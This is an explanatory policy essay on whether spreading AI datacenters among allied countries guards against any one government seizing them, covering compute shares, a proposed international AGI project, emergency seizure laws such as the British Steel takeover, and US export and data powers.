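# Does spreading AI datacenters across allied countries prevent one country from seizing them?

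## What AI datacenters hold, where they stand and who wants to spread them

An AI datacenter is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers and policy institutes argued for putting more of it in allied countries. Some gave a political reason, that spreading the machines behind the most capable AI across many countries might prevent any single government from seizing them and keeping the AI for itself.

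Compute means the processing power of AI chips and, by extension, the chips and datacenters that supply it. A datacenter's host state is the country where it stands, and its home state is the country whose law governs the company that owns or operates it. Partner states are the other countries that hold part of a shared or distributed stock of compute. Seizure means any act by which a government takes control of a datacenter against the will of its owner or partners, whether or not it uses military force.

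### Inside the building

Most of the money spent on an AI datacenter goes into the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a Bank of America estimate that IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of capital spending on a current datacenter, with the rest going to construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators. The paper's financial model values a 100-megawatt American site, which is large but too small for training the most advanced models, at roughly $10 billion over its life. Operators replace the chips and servers every three to six years, so a seized site would lose its value quickly if the government that took it could not buy replacements.

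The chips are useful only with the software and data on them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists proprietary software, training data and model weights among the high-value contents of a site. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a readable copy and enough chips can run the model. A datacenter needs the weights on its machines to serve a model to users, so under any plan to spread datacenters, each additional country that runs the model is another place where someone could copy it.

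A site also depends on power, network links and technicians. The largest planned datacenters will draw gigawatts of power, and one gigawatt is the whole output of a typical nuclear power plant. Some operators burn gas in their own turbines while they wait for a grid connection. Network links carry users' requests and the model's answers, and they let remote engineers manage the machines and load new versions of the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model running in a local datacenter falls behind its competitors unless the provider keeps updating it. Technicians on site keep the cooling and power running and replace failed parts.

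### Four forms of seizure

The crudest form of seizure is denial, in which a government shuts everyone else out by cutting the power or the network or by closing the gate, but doesn't run the datacenter itself. Denial takes no knowledge of AI. Cooling systems, transformers and generators are all weak points, and losing one can take a large cluster offline. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three sites in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The strikes caused structural damage, interrupted the power and, according to Brookings, triggered fire suppression systems whose water did further harm. A host state has much easier ways to take a datacenter offline than an outside attacker like Iran does.

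In a takeover, the government runs the machines, which requires working chips, steady power, people who understand the installation, and a model, either the one it finds there or its own. A state that already has a capable model gains from the chips alone, while a state without one gains much less unless it also gets readable weights. The government might also remove the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, is portable enough to smuggle, though some other designs are much harder to steal.

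A government can copy a model's weights without disturbing the datacenter, perhaps secretly and while the owner's staff keep working there. If it does seize the site, returning it later does not undo the copying. The government can run the copy on any sufficient set of chips it controls, wherever they are. The number of chips it has therefore limits how many copies of the model it can run at once, but has little bearing on whether it can get the model.

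Coercion is the threat to do any of these things to obtain something else, such as a trade concession or continued access to a model. The machines keep running if the threat succeeds. Even a minor host might be able to coerce others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues draw a comparison with OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and suggest that a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would be enough to do real harm if its hosts could credibly take it offline.

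### Two governments with a claim

Two governments have power over a datacenter that an American company runs in Canada. Canadian officials can send police to the site, while American officials can give orders to the company's managers, who control the software and the accounts. People discussing "where the compute is" tend to conflate these two kinds of power.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record where companies are headquartered separately from where production and operations take place. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, while production and operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory establishes government control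 by itself.

A country that hosts datacenters has mostly physical and regulatory advantages. It can inspect and tax the operator, require local partners and enforce rules on where data stays. It does not automatically control the models, and the chips and networking gear still come from abroad. The home state's advantages come from its authority over the company. Leicht's early 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* considers whether American allies could lure away a leading AI developer. It argues that Washington could cut off a developer that tried to leave by placing export controls on chips and on remote access to American datacenters.

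Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. If one of them builds its next site in Norway instead of Texas, the site will still belong to a company based in the United States.

### Where the compute stands

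A country's compute share, s, is the fraction of the world's total compute located on its territory. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that s was about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, measured by GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the main type of AI chip). Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 14 percent for China and less than 5 percent for the European Union. These numbers come from limited data, since Epoch AI's dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity at the time.

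A newer estimate based on customs records gives similar figures. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, including the Gulf states. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78 percent, as 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak. China's share is probably the least certain of these figures, because smugglers have supplied a good part of it. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips smuggled in through 2025 range from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

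The allies that would have to counterbalance the United States currently have very little AI computing power. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, more than thirteen times the 79,000 in the other six G7 members together. The count is clearly partial, since Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, but nothing suggests that a full count would much improve the allies' relative position. All the major publicly reported AI datacenters in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than one campus that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

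*US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) describes an Epoch count of more than 60 very large datacenters, in operation or under construction in July 2026, which together represent about 27 percent of deployed AI compute. A government that wanted all the compute on its soil would therefore have to seize many smaller sites as well, though it might need only one building to get a particular model.

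These shares can change quickly because the stock is growing so fast. Stanford HAI reports that it has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that pace, today's chips will make up about 30 percent of the stock in a year. If half of all new chips went to the United States from now on, the US share s would fall from 0.72 to about 0.57 after one year (0.30 × 0.72 + 0.70 × 0.50) and to about 0.52 after two. The present concentration is therefore a weaker obstacle to spreading compute than it looks, provided that the allies can build the datacenters.

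It is doubtful that they can build in time. Chips cost about the same everywhere, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that speed matters more to investors than power prices or taxes. In their model, a year's delay costs an American datacenter about $550 million. They estimate that a typical large project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Left to themselves, companies will mostly keep building where they already build.

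### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the fullest plan for spreading compute to guard against seizure. He proposes that a coalition of democracies together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can, and do it more cheaply. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network.

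The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, make essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would not be a founder, so that China is more likely to join later. Members would stop training frontier models (the most capable of their day) outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

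The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the other founders would share 15 percent. A simple majority settles most questions, so the American government would decide those alone. This is deliberate, as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Those decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the second condition, so the United States could reach two thirds with the votes of countries that bought in later, even if every other founder objected.

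The plan has three further safeguards in case a government ignores the voting rules. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The datacenters would have kill switches, which let someone outside stop the chips from working, and the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to them. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds agreed. MacAskill warns that the United States might take full control of the datacenters once AGI exists.

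Unlocking the weights would require two thirds of the nine founders, or six. The five English-speaking founders would be one short, and any four founders could block it. On paper, this is a serious obstacle to copying the weights and to a takeover that depends on the project's own model. It would not stop the United States from running another model on the chips it holds.

The switches raise a harder problem because the plan does not specify whether one government may use them alone. If it may, New Zealand could halt a project whose largest training runs might cost a trillion dollars, and every founder could coerce the others by threatening to do the same. If several governments must agree, the United States needs only to win over or frighten enough of them to prevent the switches' use. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept the switches. He mentions a milder version in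 which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

Half of the project's chips would be in the United States, but so would many commercial chips the project does not own. After a break, the American government could try to seize both, so its real s would be 0.5 only if the project had absorbed practically all the compute in the member countries.

MacAskill describes the piece as closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications, and as part of a line of research he does not plan to continue. He expects the specifics to be "almost certainly off-base". He gives the United States 50 percent to make the plan more feasible, and offers no calculation showing that seizure stops being worthwhile at that share. He tentatively thinks an international project is desirable, but worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power it might bring.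 The plan is still useful for debate because it is specific enough for critics to identify errors in particular parts.

### Whom the other proposals guard against

Leicht also worries about the United States, though mainly as AI developers' home country. He wrote after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar the company from contracts with the Pentagon and with defense contractors. Leicht thinks moving such a company to Europe outright is hopeless. Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online, while the EU's entire public supercomputing network had roughly 57,000 AI chips. He would prefer that "a sizeable minority" of American developers' compute, and some of their business, move to allied democracies over time.

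Leicht sees the host's power to shut down a datacenter as a benefit. A group of countries that could take 10 percent of the world's inference compute (the computing power used to run trained models for users) offline could drive up prices everywhere, so others would have to bargain with it. A host could also enforce its contracts by shutting down the datacenter of a developer that withheld its latest model. Leicht argues that this threat need not deter companies from building there, because every government can shut down the datacenters on its territory and a company that has just been threatened at home has reason to divide its risk.

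That seems right, but the plan needs American consent, at least while the sites are being built. Leicht wants the allies to present it to Washington as investment in American firms, and would let the US government set limits on how much technology leaves the country. Because the US could veto the sites during construction, they would be a weak check on it until they are finished.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of China, and they warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf monarchies, which have close ties to Beijing and lie within range of Iranian drones. They propose a loose coalition under American leadership, with no formal international structure and therefore no voting shares or divided keys. They present spreading compute among allies as protection against local failure and local politics, because a network of sites can survive the loss of one. They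 grant that allies' worries about American reliability are understandable, but maintain that American technology, capital and leadership remain indispensable.

Brookings focuses on the risk from host countries, including friendly ones. Local law may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. If a large part of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the hosts would gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and could use it in a diplomatic dispute. Moving the machines home would be too expensive to offer a quick solution. The paper, which opens a longer research project, considers which workloads belong in which countries and on what terms. It does not reject foreign hosting.

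Leicht sees a Canadian or French government's ability to switch off an American company's datacenter as a restraint on Washington, while Brookings sees the same ability as a danger to Washington. When a datacenter moves abroad, the United States loses the power it had as host, but the American operator remains under American law, and the new host government gains the power to shut the site down. Whether spreading datacenters makes seizure harder therefore depends on which government might seize them.

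Abecassis and colleagues come closest to guarding against both the states that host datacenters and the home states of the companies that own them. They propose a joint AI program of middle-sized economies, excluding the United States and China, and advise it to minimize its use of compute that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. That would remove outsiders from both roles, but the program would give up most of the world's chips. Members would still have to trust whichever of them hosted the machines.

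## How a host government takes control of a datacenter

To run a datacenter against its owner's will, a host government needs a legal order, a way to serve it on the operator, control of the site, working power and network connections, and people who can keep the machines running. It also needs the administrator accounts, the logins that control all the machines. Governments have long experience taking over factories, and most of these steps are no harder at a datacenter. Getting the accounts is harder, because the people who hold them may be in another country.

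### The takeover of British Steel

A British steelworks shows how quickly a democracy can take over a foreign-owned plant. In March 2025 the Chinese company Jingye owned British Steel, whose Scunthorpe site had the last two working blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. It turned down a government offer of £500 million towards electric furnaces and announced it would consult its workforce on closing the blast furnaces. On 28 March, when officials advised ministers not to intervene, the business department had no budget or legal power to do so, according to *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

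Three days later the department learned of cancelled orders and diverted cargoes, which left the site with only days' worth of spare raw materials. A blast furnace that cools down is costly and complicated to restart. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but talks with Jingye on 9 and 10 April produced no agreement. On Saturday 12 April Parliament returned from its Easter recess and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*. Jingye (2026) complained in a formal statement that this took "just six hours".

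Officials and their advisers from the accounting firm Ernst & Young were on the site that evening. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. By Monday British Steel had an interim chief executive, and on Tuesday raw materials arrived at the nearby port. On 22 April the company announced that it had secured the operation of both furnaces. Even so, three days later the site was one day away from falling to its minimum stock of iron ore pellets.

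The owner lost physical control before the government had any legal right to take it. Around 8 a.m. on the Saturday, hours before Parliament met, workers who feared a rapid shutdown reportedly stopped Jingye executives from entering sensitive parts of the plant, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK government move to save British Steel Scunthorpe plant*. Police came and the executives left. LBC's *Race to save British Steel from permanent shutdown* (2025) quotes Jonathan Reynolds, then business secretary, calling the period before he had legal control "a bit of a grey area".

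The government went from having no legal power to full control in only fifteen days, but it had already considered emergency intervention, including new legislation, in October 2024 and worked out costs in March. The plant's employees, about 4,000 people, also had a strong reason to help, since Jingye was about to close the furnaces. Jingye's main hold over the plant was the supply of ore and coal, which the government could buy elsewhere. An AI company's hold over a datacenter would be its logins, software and latest models, which the government could not buy from another supplier.

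The government had spent £377 million on the intervention by the end of January 2026, about £1.3 million a day, and the National Audit Office warned that the total could exceed £1.5 billion in 2028. The plant missed its production target almost every week, partly because of old equipment and years of poor maintenance.

Jingye owned all the shares until 16 July 2026, when ministers transferred them into public ownership, a day after the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law. According to a memorandum laid before the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, the bill lets the minister take over a steel company's securities or its property. These powers expire after two years unless the minister extends them. Ministers carried out the transfer outside working hours. Blair McDougall, a business minister, apologized to the House of Commons because the regulations had come into force before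 Parliament saw them, and cited "significant commercial and diplomatic sensitivities", according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), the official record of the debate. He said the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn to judge what compensation was due, "and that could be nil". Jingye has begun consultations under an investment treaty and reserves the right to go to arbitration.

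### The same steps at a datacenter

A legal order has to bind the right company. One firm may own the datacenter building, another the chips, and a third the model that runs on them. An order against the landlord lets officials into the building but gives them no authority over the AI developer. The operator can delay at this stage by asking a court to suspend the order, or by lobbying if the government still needs a new law. If the government already has the power, or parliament is willing to grant it in a day, the operator may have only hours.

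Those hours matter much more at a datacenter than at a steelworks. A steelmaker can't move a blast furnace overnight, but an AI company with a little warning could delete the model weights from the site, cancel the site's access to its other systems and send its users' requests to machines elsewhere. It would lose the use of the chips but keep the model, provided it had another copy. A government that wants the model therefore has good reason to give no notice. It can do that most easily by using an existing legal power, because a parliamentary debate over a new one would warn the company.

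Taking control of the site is the step the operator can do least to prevent. The guards are private employees subject to local law, and they will not fight the police. A locked server hall would cause some delay, but probably not much, because the government can bring in locksmiths and cutting tools.

The host also controls the grid power and the cables that leave the site. If it only wants to deny others the use of the datacenter, cutting these is enough. If it wants to run the machines, it has to decide whether to keep the network connection open. While the connection is open, the operator's engineers can log in from abroad and erase data or lock the machines. Cutting it prevents that, but also cuts off the remote engineers, software updates and any outside service that the machines rely on to check who is logging in. A cautious government would probably cut the connection first and try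 to rebuild what it needs afterwards, so the datacenter would be out of service for a while.

The government also needs staff. Under the British steel law, if the company disobeys the minister's directions or seems likely to, the minister can require help from anyone on the premises and from anyone who has dealings with the company or the assets. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A similar law for datacenters would cover the technicians, the electricity supplier and the network company, but it would be much less useful against a software engineer in California. Local technicians may not have the passwords, and they can do a job badly without openly refusing. They are also less likely than the Scunthorpe workers to see the government as their rescuer.

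The operator's position is strongest when the government asks for the administrator accounts. The British steel law treats anything the minister does under these powers as done by the company, so the minister could legally appoint a new administrator, but that person would still need the passwords and keys to control the machines. The government could threaten the company's local managers with prosecution, but that achieves little if the company has made sure that nobody in the host country can unlock the system.

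Without the accounts, the government could still erase the machines and install its own software, as someone with physical possession of ordinary servers usually can. It would then have the chips but not the operator's model.

The problems with passwords, staff and updates arise only if the operator resists. If it obeys, its own employees run the machines under government instructions. The British law was written with that in mind. The minister first gives directions to the company, and can take over the plant only if the company disobeys or there is a risk that it will, or that someone will frustrate the directions. A host government would probably much prefer to frighten the operator into obeying than to take over a datacenter whose staff have left.

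### Emergency powers in four likely hosts

The legal order is easier to get in some countries than in others. The table compares laws in four countries that might host AI datacenters for a coalition. Only the Australian law deals specifically with computer systems.

| Law | Trigger | What the government may order | Court review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act (1950) | The president judges it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Companies must accept government orders and put them first; the president may allocate materials, services and facilities | Federal courts | Payment for the work ordered; the Constitution requires "just compensation" for property taken |
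| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | A block on dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest; confiscation only after an attack or during armed hostilities | Federal courts | None specified for a freeze |
| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act (2025) | Steelmaking assets have stopped working or may stop, and the minister sees a public interest in their use | Directions to the company, then entry by force and full control | No appeal in the Act, so only general judicial review | The minister may pay it |
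| Dutch Goods Availability Act (1952) | A need to keep goods available for an emergency | Orders to companies about the goods they hold or make | Administrative courts | The constitution requires it for expropriation |
| Australian Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (2018, extended in 2021) | A serious cyber incident that threatens the country's stability, defense or security | Information, specified actions and, as a last resort, direct intervention in the computers | Limited, mainly under the constitution | The constitution requires "just terms" for property acquired |

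The United States matters most because it has nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute. Its Defense Production Act is broad but does not give the president a general right to seize property. The original 1950 Act included a power to requisition, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could still use the Act to claim so much of the country's computing power for its own AI project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their datacenters, but the result could be much like nationalization. She notes that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but that the plan's feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

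The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest, though the owner keeps title. The president can confiscate the property only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part in or supported the attack. In peacetime, the president could therefore use this law to freeze an ally's share of a datacenter in Texas, but not to confiscate it.

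Shared ownership may even make a freeze easier. IEEPA gives the president little power over a purely American datacenter, because the law requires a foreign interest in the property. In a joint project like the one MacAskill proposes, the partner states would have an interest in the machines on American soil, which could bring them under the law. The president would still have to declare an emergency over a threat from abroad, but presidents have declared many such emergencies, so partners should not rely much on that requirement.

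The main constitutional limit comes from another steel dispute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, though no statute authorized it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could not take private property on his own authority. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when he acts against its will.

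*Youngstown* makes it hard for a president to take over datacenters by executive order alone, but it does not stop Congress from authorizing a takeover. The protection is also slow. The Court ruled almost eight weeks after the government seized the steel mills, and the companies' own executives were left in charge of them in the meantime. The owners got their mills back having lost little that money could not replace, but a government that held a datacenter for eight weeks would have more than enough time to copy a model.

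Britain's 2025 steel law applies only to steelmakers, so a minister could not use it on a datacenter. But Parliament passed that law on the day the government needed it, and British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a government with a reliable majority can pass a similar law for datacenters. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticizes the steel law for giving the minister wide discretion and Parliament little ability to check its use. Ministers also already have emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In a grave emergency, they can make regulations, including regulations to requisition or confiscate property with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

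The Dutch Goods Availability Act is a Cold War statute that attracted little attention until September 2025, when the economy minister used it to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. A government could use such a veto to stop an operator from removing its chips or closing a site, but it is less clear that the veto would let the government run the site. Chips are plainly goods under the act, but it would be harder to argue that model weights are. A separate Dutch law from 1962 allows outright requisition and provides for compensation.

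Australia's law comes closest to describing what a government would have to do inside a datacenter. If a serious cyber incident has affected an important facility, or is about to, the home affairs minister can authorize officials to demand information or direct the company to act. If the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, and the prime minister and defense minister both agree, the minister can authorize the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to install programs on the facility's computers, disconnect machines, and copy, change or delete data.

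These powers are meant for defense against hackers. An intervention can last at most twenty days, and the law covers only datacenters that serve the government or other critical industries. A government could not use it in good faith to take over an AI company's business. But a government acting in bad faith would need only a plausible incident to gain lawful access to the machines, and twenty days is again long enough to copy a model if the agency can read what it finds there.

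Statutes alone are a poor basis for ranking these countries. The United Kingdom had no specific power over British Steel two weeks before it took control. The United States has had a powerful production law for seventy-five years, but it has also had a Supreme Court precedent against seizure for nearly as long. How safe a partner state's machines are also depends on how quickly the host country's legislature could pass a new law and whether its courts could stop the government before it reached the data. In all four countries, a court is more likely to rule on whether a seizure was lawful after it has happened.

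### Control without a takeover

A government can also get much of what it wants by asking. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source familiar with the matter and calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff about plans for a limited rollout. The administration did not have to show it had the legal power to demand this, and a court would have had no order to review.

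Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year was much less friendly. Anthropic was then the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it let the military use its technology for "all lawful uses" (Metz 2026, *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*). He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company. When the two sides failed to agree, he declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government rarely applies to an American company.

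The designation put commercial pressure on Anthropic but gave the government no control over any chips. Leicht argued at the time that it was especially damaging because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public on the strength of its business with governments and their contractors. He thought the courts might overturn the designation, but that this offered "only faint relief" because the company was also pursuing volatile infrastructure contracts and racing OpenAI to the stock market. That seems a fair account of how such pressure works, though the threat alone was not enough to make Anthropic give in to the ultimatum.

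Partner states could lose a lot through requests like the one to OpenAI. If an American company agreed to keep its newest model from foreign users, a datacenter in the Netherlands would be left running an older one, even if its staff, power and accounts were unaffected. The Dutch government could not easily put the same pressure on the company. It can threaten to seize the building, but it is not one of the company's largest customers and does not regulate its headquarters.

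## How the operator's home government reaches datacenters abroad

A country that hosts a datacenter can block access to it and cut the power, but if an American company runs the machines, the US government has a large say in what they do. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran the datacenters in ten allied countries, all ten would depend on companies subject to the same government. The US government can order a company to stop serving a site, block sales of new chips to the site or demand the data on its machines. It can also discourage the company from building abroad.

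### Who runs the datacenters outside the United States

International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected public information on 775 datacenter projects outside the United States to find out how much foreign compute American companies operate (*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2026).

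In 2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it gave no clear answer. They checked every entry themselves. They found existing and planned projects in 123 countries, representing $360 billion of investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

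American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the investment was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of all investment, and those operated by companies from the host country for only 11 percent.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. They conclude that the US government could have a legal claim over about 76 percent of the world total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). With Epoch AI's more recent figure of 72 percent for AI compute, the same calculation gives about 85 percent, or 81 percent if all the compute in China is out of reach.

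Spreading datacenters across countries achieves little if the operators stay the same. By the same arithmetic, if the American share s fell from 0.72 to 0.5 and American companies still ran 48 percent of everything abroad, the US government's reach would fall only from 85 percent to 74 percent. In MacAskill's plan it might not fall at all, because the project would quite likely hire American companies.

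These figures are rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, partly because some planned sites had not announced one. American companies account for about 75 percent of the rest, so 48 percent may be too low. But China discloses little about its datacenters, which would make the global figure too high. The search question also included "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up more government-backed sites and fewer ordinary commercial ones than a random sample would. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, and the world's stock of AI compute has grown roughly tenfold since then.

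A legal claim over a datacenter also doesn't guarantee control of it. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments can have claims over the same datacenter, and that the outcome depends on enforcement, international agreements and whether the company cooperates.

### Orders, chips and data

The American government's most direct option is to order the company to act. The company's engineers in California could close a foreign site's accounts, erase the model weights there or cut off a particular customer. They could also run jobs for the American government on the foreign machines, perhaps without the host country noticing. IEEPA, the emergency powers law, is much better suited to forbidding a company from dealing with a foreign government than to making it do new work for the American government.

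The host country can cut the network, which causes an outage. It can also make it a crime for the company to obey its home government. The company would then have to break one country's law, and most would probably side with the country where they have their headquarters and largest market. A more useful precaution is for the host to insist before construction that local staff hold administrator accounts and that the site can run without any servers in the United States. If ties were cut, the site could then keep running its existing model, though it would get no new versions.

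New chips are harder to replace. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. Nvidia is subject to American export rules, which can still apply to a chip after it is sold. Nvidia also signs the low-level software that its chips accept.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how far American export controls extend. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers anywhere in the world now need an American license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to datacenters that provide significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is tiny for an AI datacenter. Sites that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license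 or "face future export restrictions". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting machines in third countries.

The United States could use the same method against an ally. An export rule can make the next delivery of chips depend on how the owner uses the chips a datacenter already has, though it can't switch those off. The host could keep using its old chips and look for other suppliers, but none outside the American export system are comparable.

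American export rules can put pressure on foreign companies. By 1986 the airline British Caledonian had sold two European-built Airbuses that seemed likely to end up in Libya, which was then under American sanctions. UK Treasury's *Sanctions Against Libya Following Acts of Terrorism* (1986), a file of internal government papers, records that exporting the aircraft broke no British law, although their spare engines needed a license. But about 30 percent of each aircraft's value was of American origin, and the airline earned about a third of its revenue on American routes. British officials doubted that it could continue in its existing form if the United States imposed a very heavy fine or denied it American technology. They considered guaranteeing up to £75 million of borrowing so that it could buy the aircraft back.

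Model updates are even easier to withhold, because the developer can simply not send them. The November rule abolished an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had never enforced, so Washington might need a new rule to forbid a company from sending weights to an ally. It may be able to get the same result by asking, as its request to OpenAI showed. Leicht's answer is for the ally to threaten to shut down the developer's local datacenter, but this gives the ally little leverage unless the developer badly needs those chips.

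The home government can also demand data. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. The main American statute, the CLOUD Act of 2018, is meant for criminal investigations and is poorly suited to demanding a whole AI model. The US government would rarely need it for that, since an American developer keeps a copy of its model at home. A partner state that runs its own model on American-operated machines is more exposed. A law against disclosure would help that state only if the company obeyed it over the American law, so preventing the operator from reading the model would be a better protection.

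### Libya's dollars in London

In one well-known case, a foreign location did defeat an American order. On 8 January 1986, President Reagan froze the Libyan government's property, including anything held by the "overseas branches" of American companies. Bankers Trust, a New York bank with a London branch, held deposits for the Libyan Arab Foreign Bank, which had ties to the Libyan government. Britain had imposed no freeze. According to *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, a law journal note on the case, repaying the money was illegal under New York law but legal under English law.

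The Libyan bank used a New York account for its daily payments and a London account that paid interest. At 2 p.m. each day Bankers Trust checked the New York balance and was supposed to move anything above $500,000 to London, in multiples of $100,000. On 8 January the London account held $131.5 million, and another $161.4 million was due to move there from New York. Bankers Trust did not send it, and the freeze order came at 4:10 p.m.

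The afternoon before the order, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Bankers Trust's chairman to report any unusual Libyan transfers, according to Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co.*, a summary for law students. The New York Fed president also repeatedly urged the chairman to speak to the Treasury secretary before releasing any money. The chairman was on the phone with the secretary when he learned of the order. In April the Libyan bank asked for its money, Bankers Trust refused, and the Libyan bank sued in London.

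The British government quietly helped the American side. According to UK Treasury papers, officials tried to be "as helpful as possible to the US", although they would have preferred the freeze not to cover London branches. The Bank of England suggested possible expert witnesses. Officials also drafted a line for the Attorney General to use in a speech in Washington, promising that Britain would "not object to this particular measure and will not undermine it". The promise could not settle whether American law applied, but officials hoped that, if the court found that it did, the promise would discourage the court from setting that law aside on grounds of public policy.

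In September 1987 Mr Justice Staughton ruled for the Libyan bank. An English court will excuse a party from performing a contract if the law governing the contract forbids performance, or if performance requires an illegal act in the country where it has to take place. Bankers Trust had argued that both exceptions applied, because New York law governed the deposit and a customer could withdraw such large dollar sums only through electronic clearing systems in the United States.

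According to *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co* (1988), an American case note, the judge concluded that the arrangement was probably governed partly by English law and partly by New York law. He also concluded that a bank's branches can count as separate from its head office for some purposes. He held that English law governed the London account. The customer could demand banknotes, which the bank could hand over in London without doing anything in New York. He also held Bankers Trust liable for the money it should have moved at 2 p.m.

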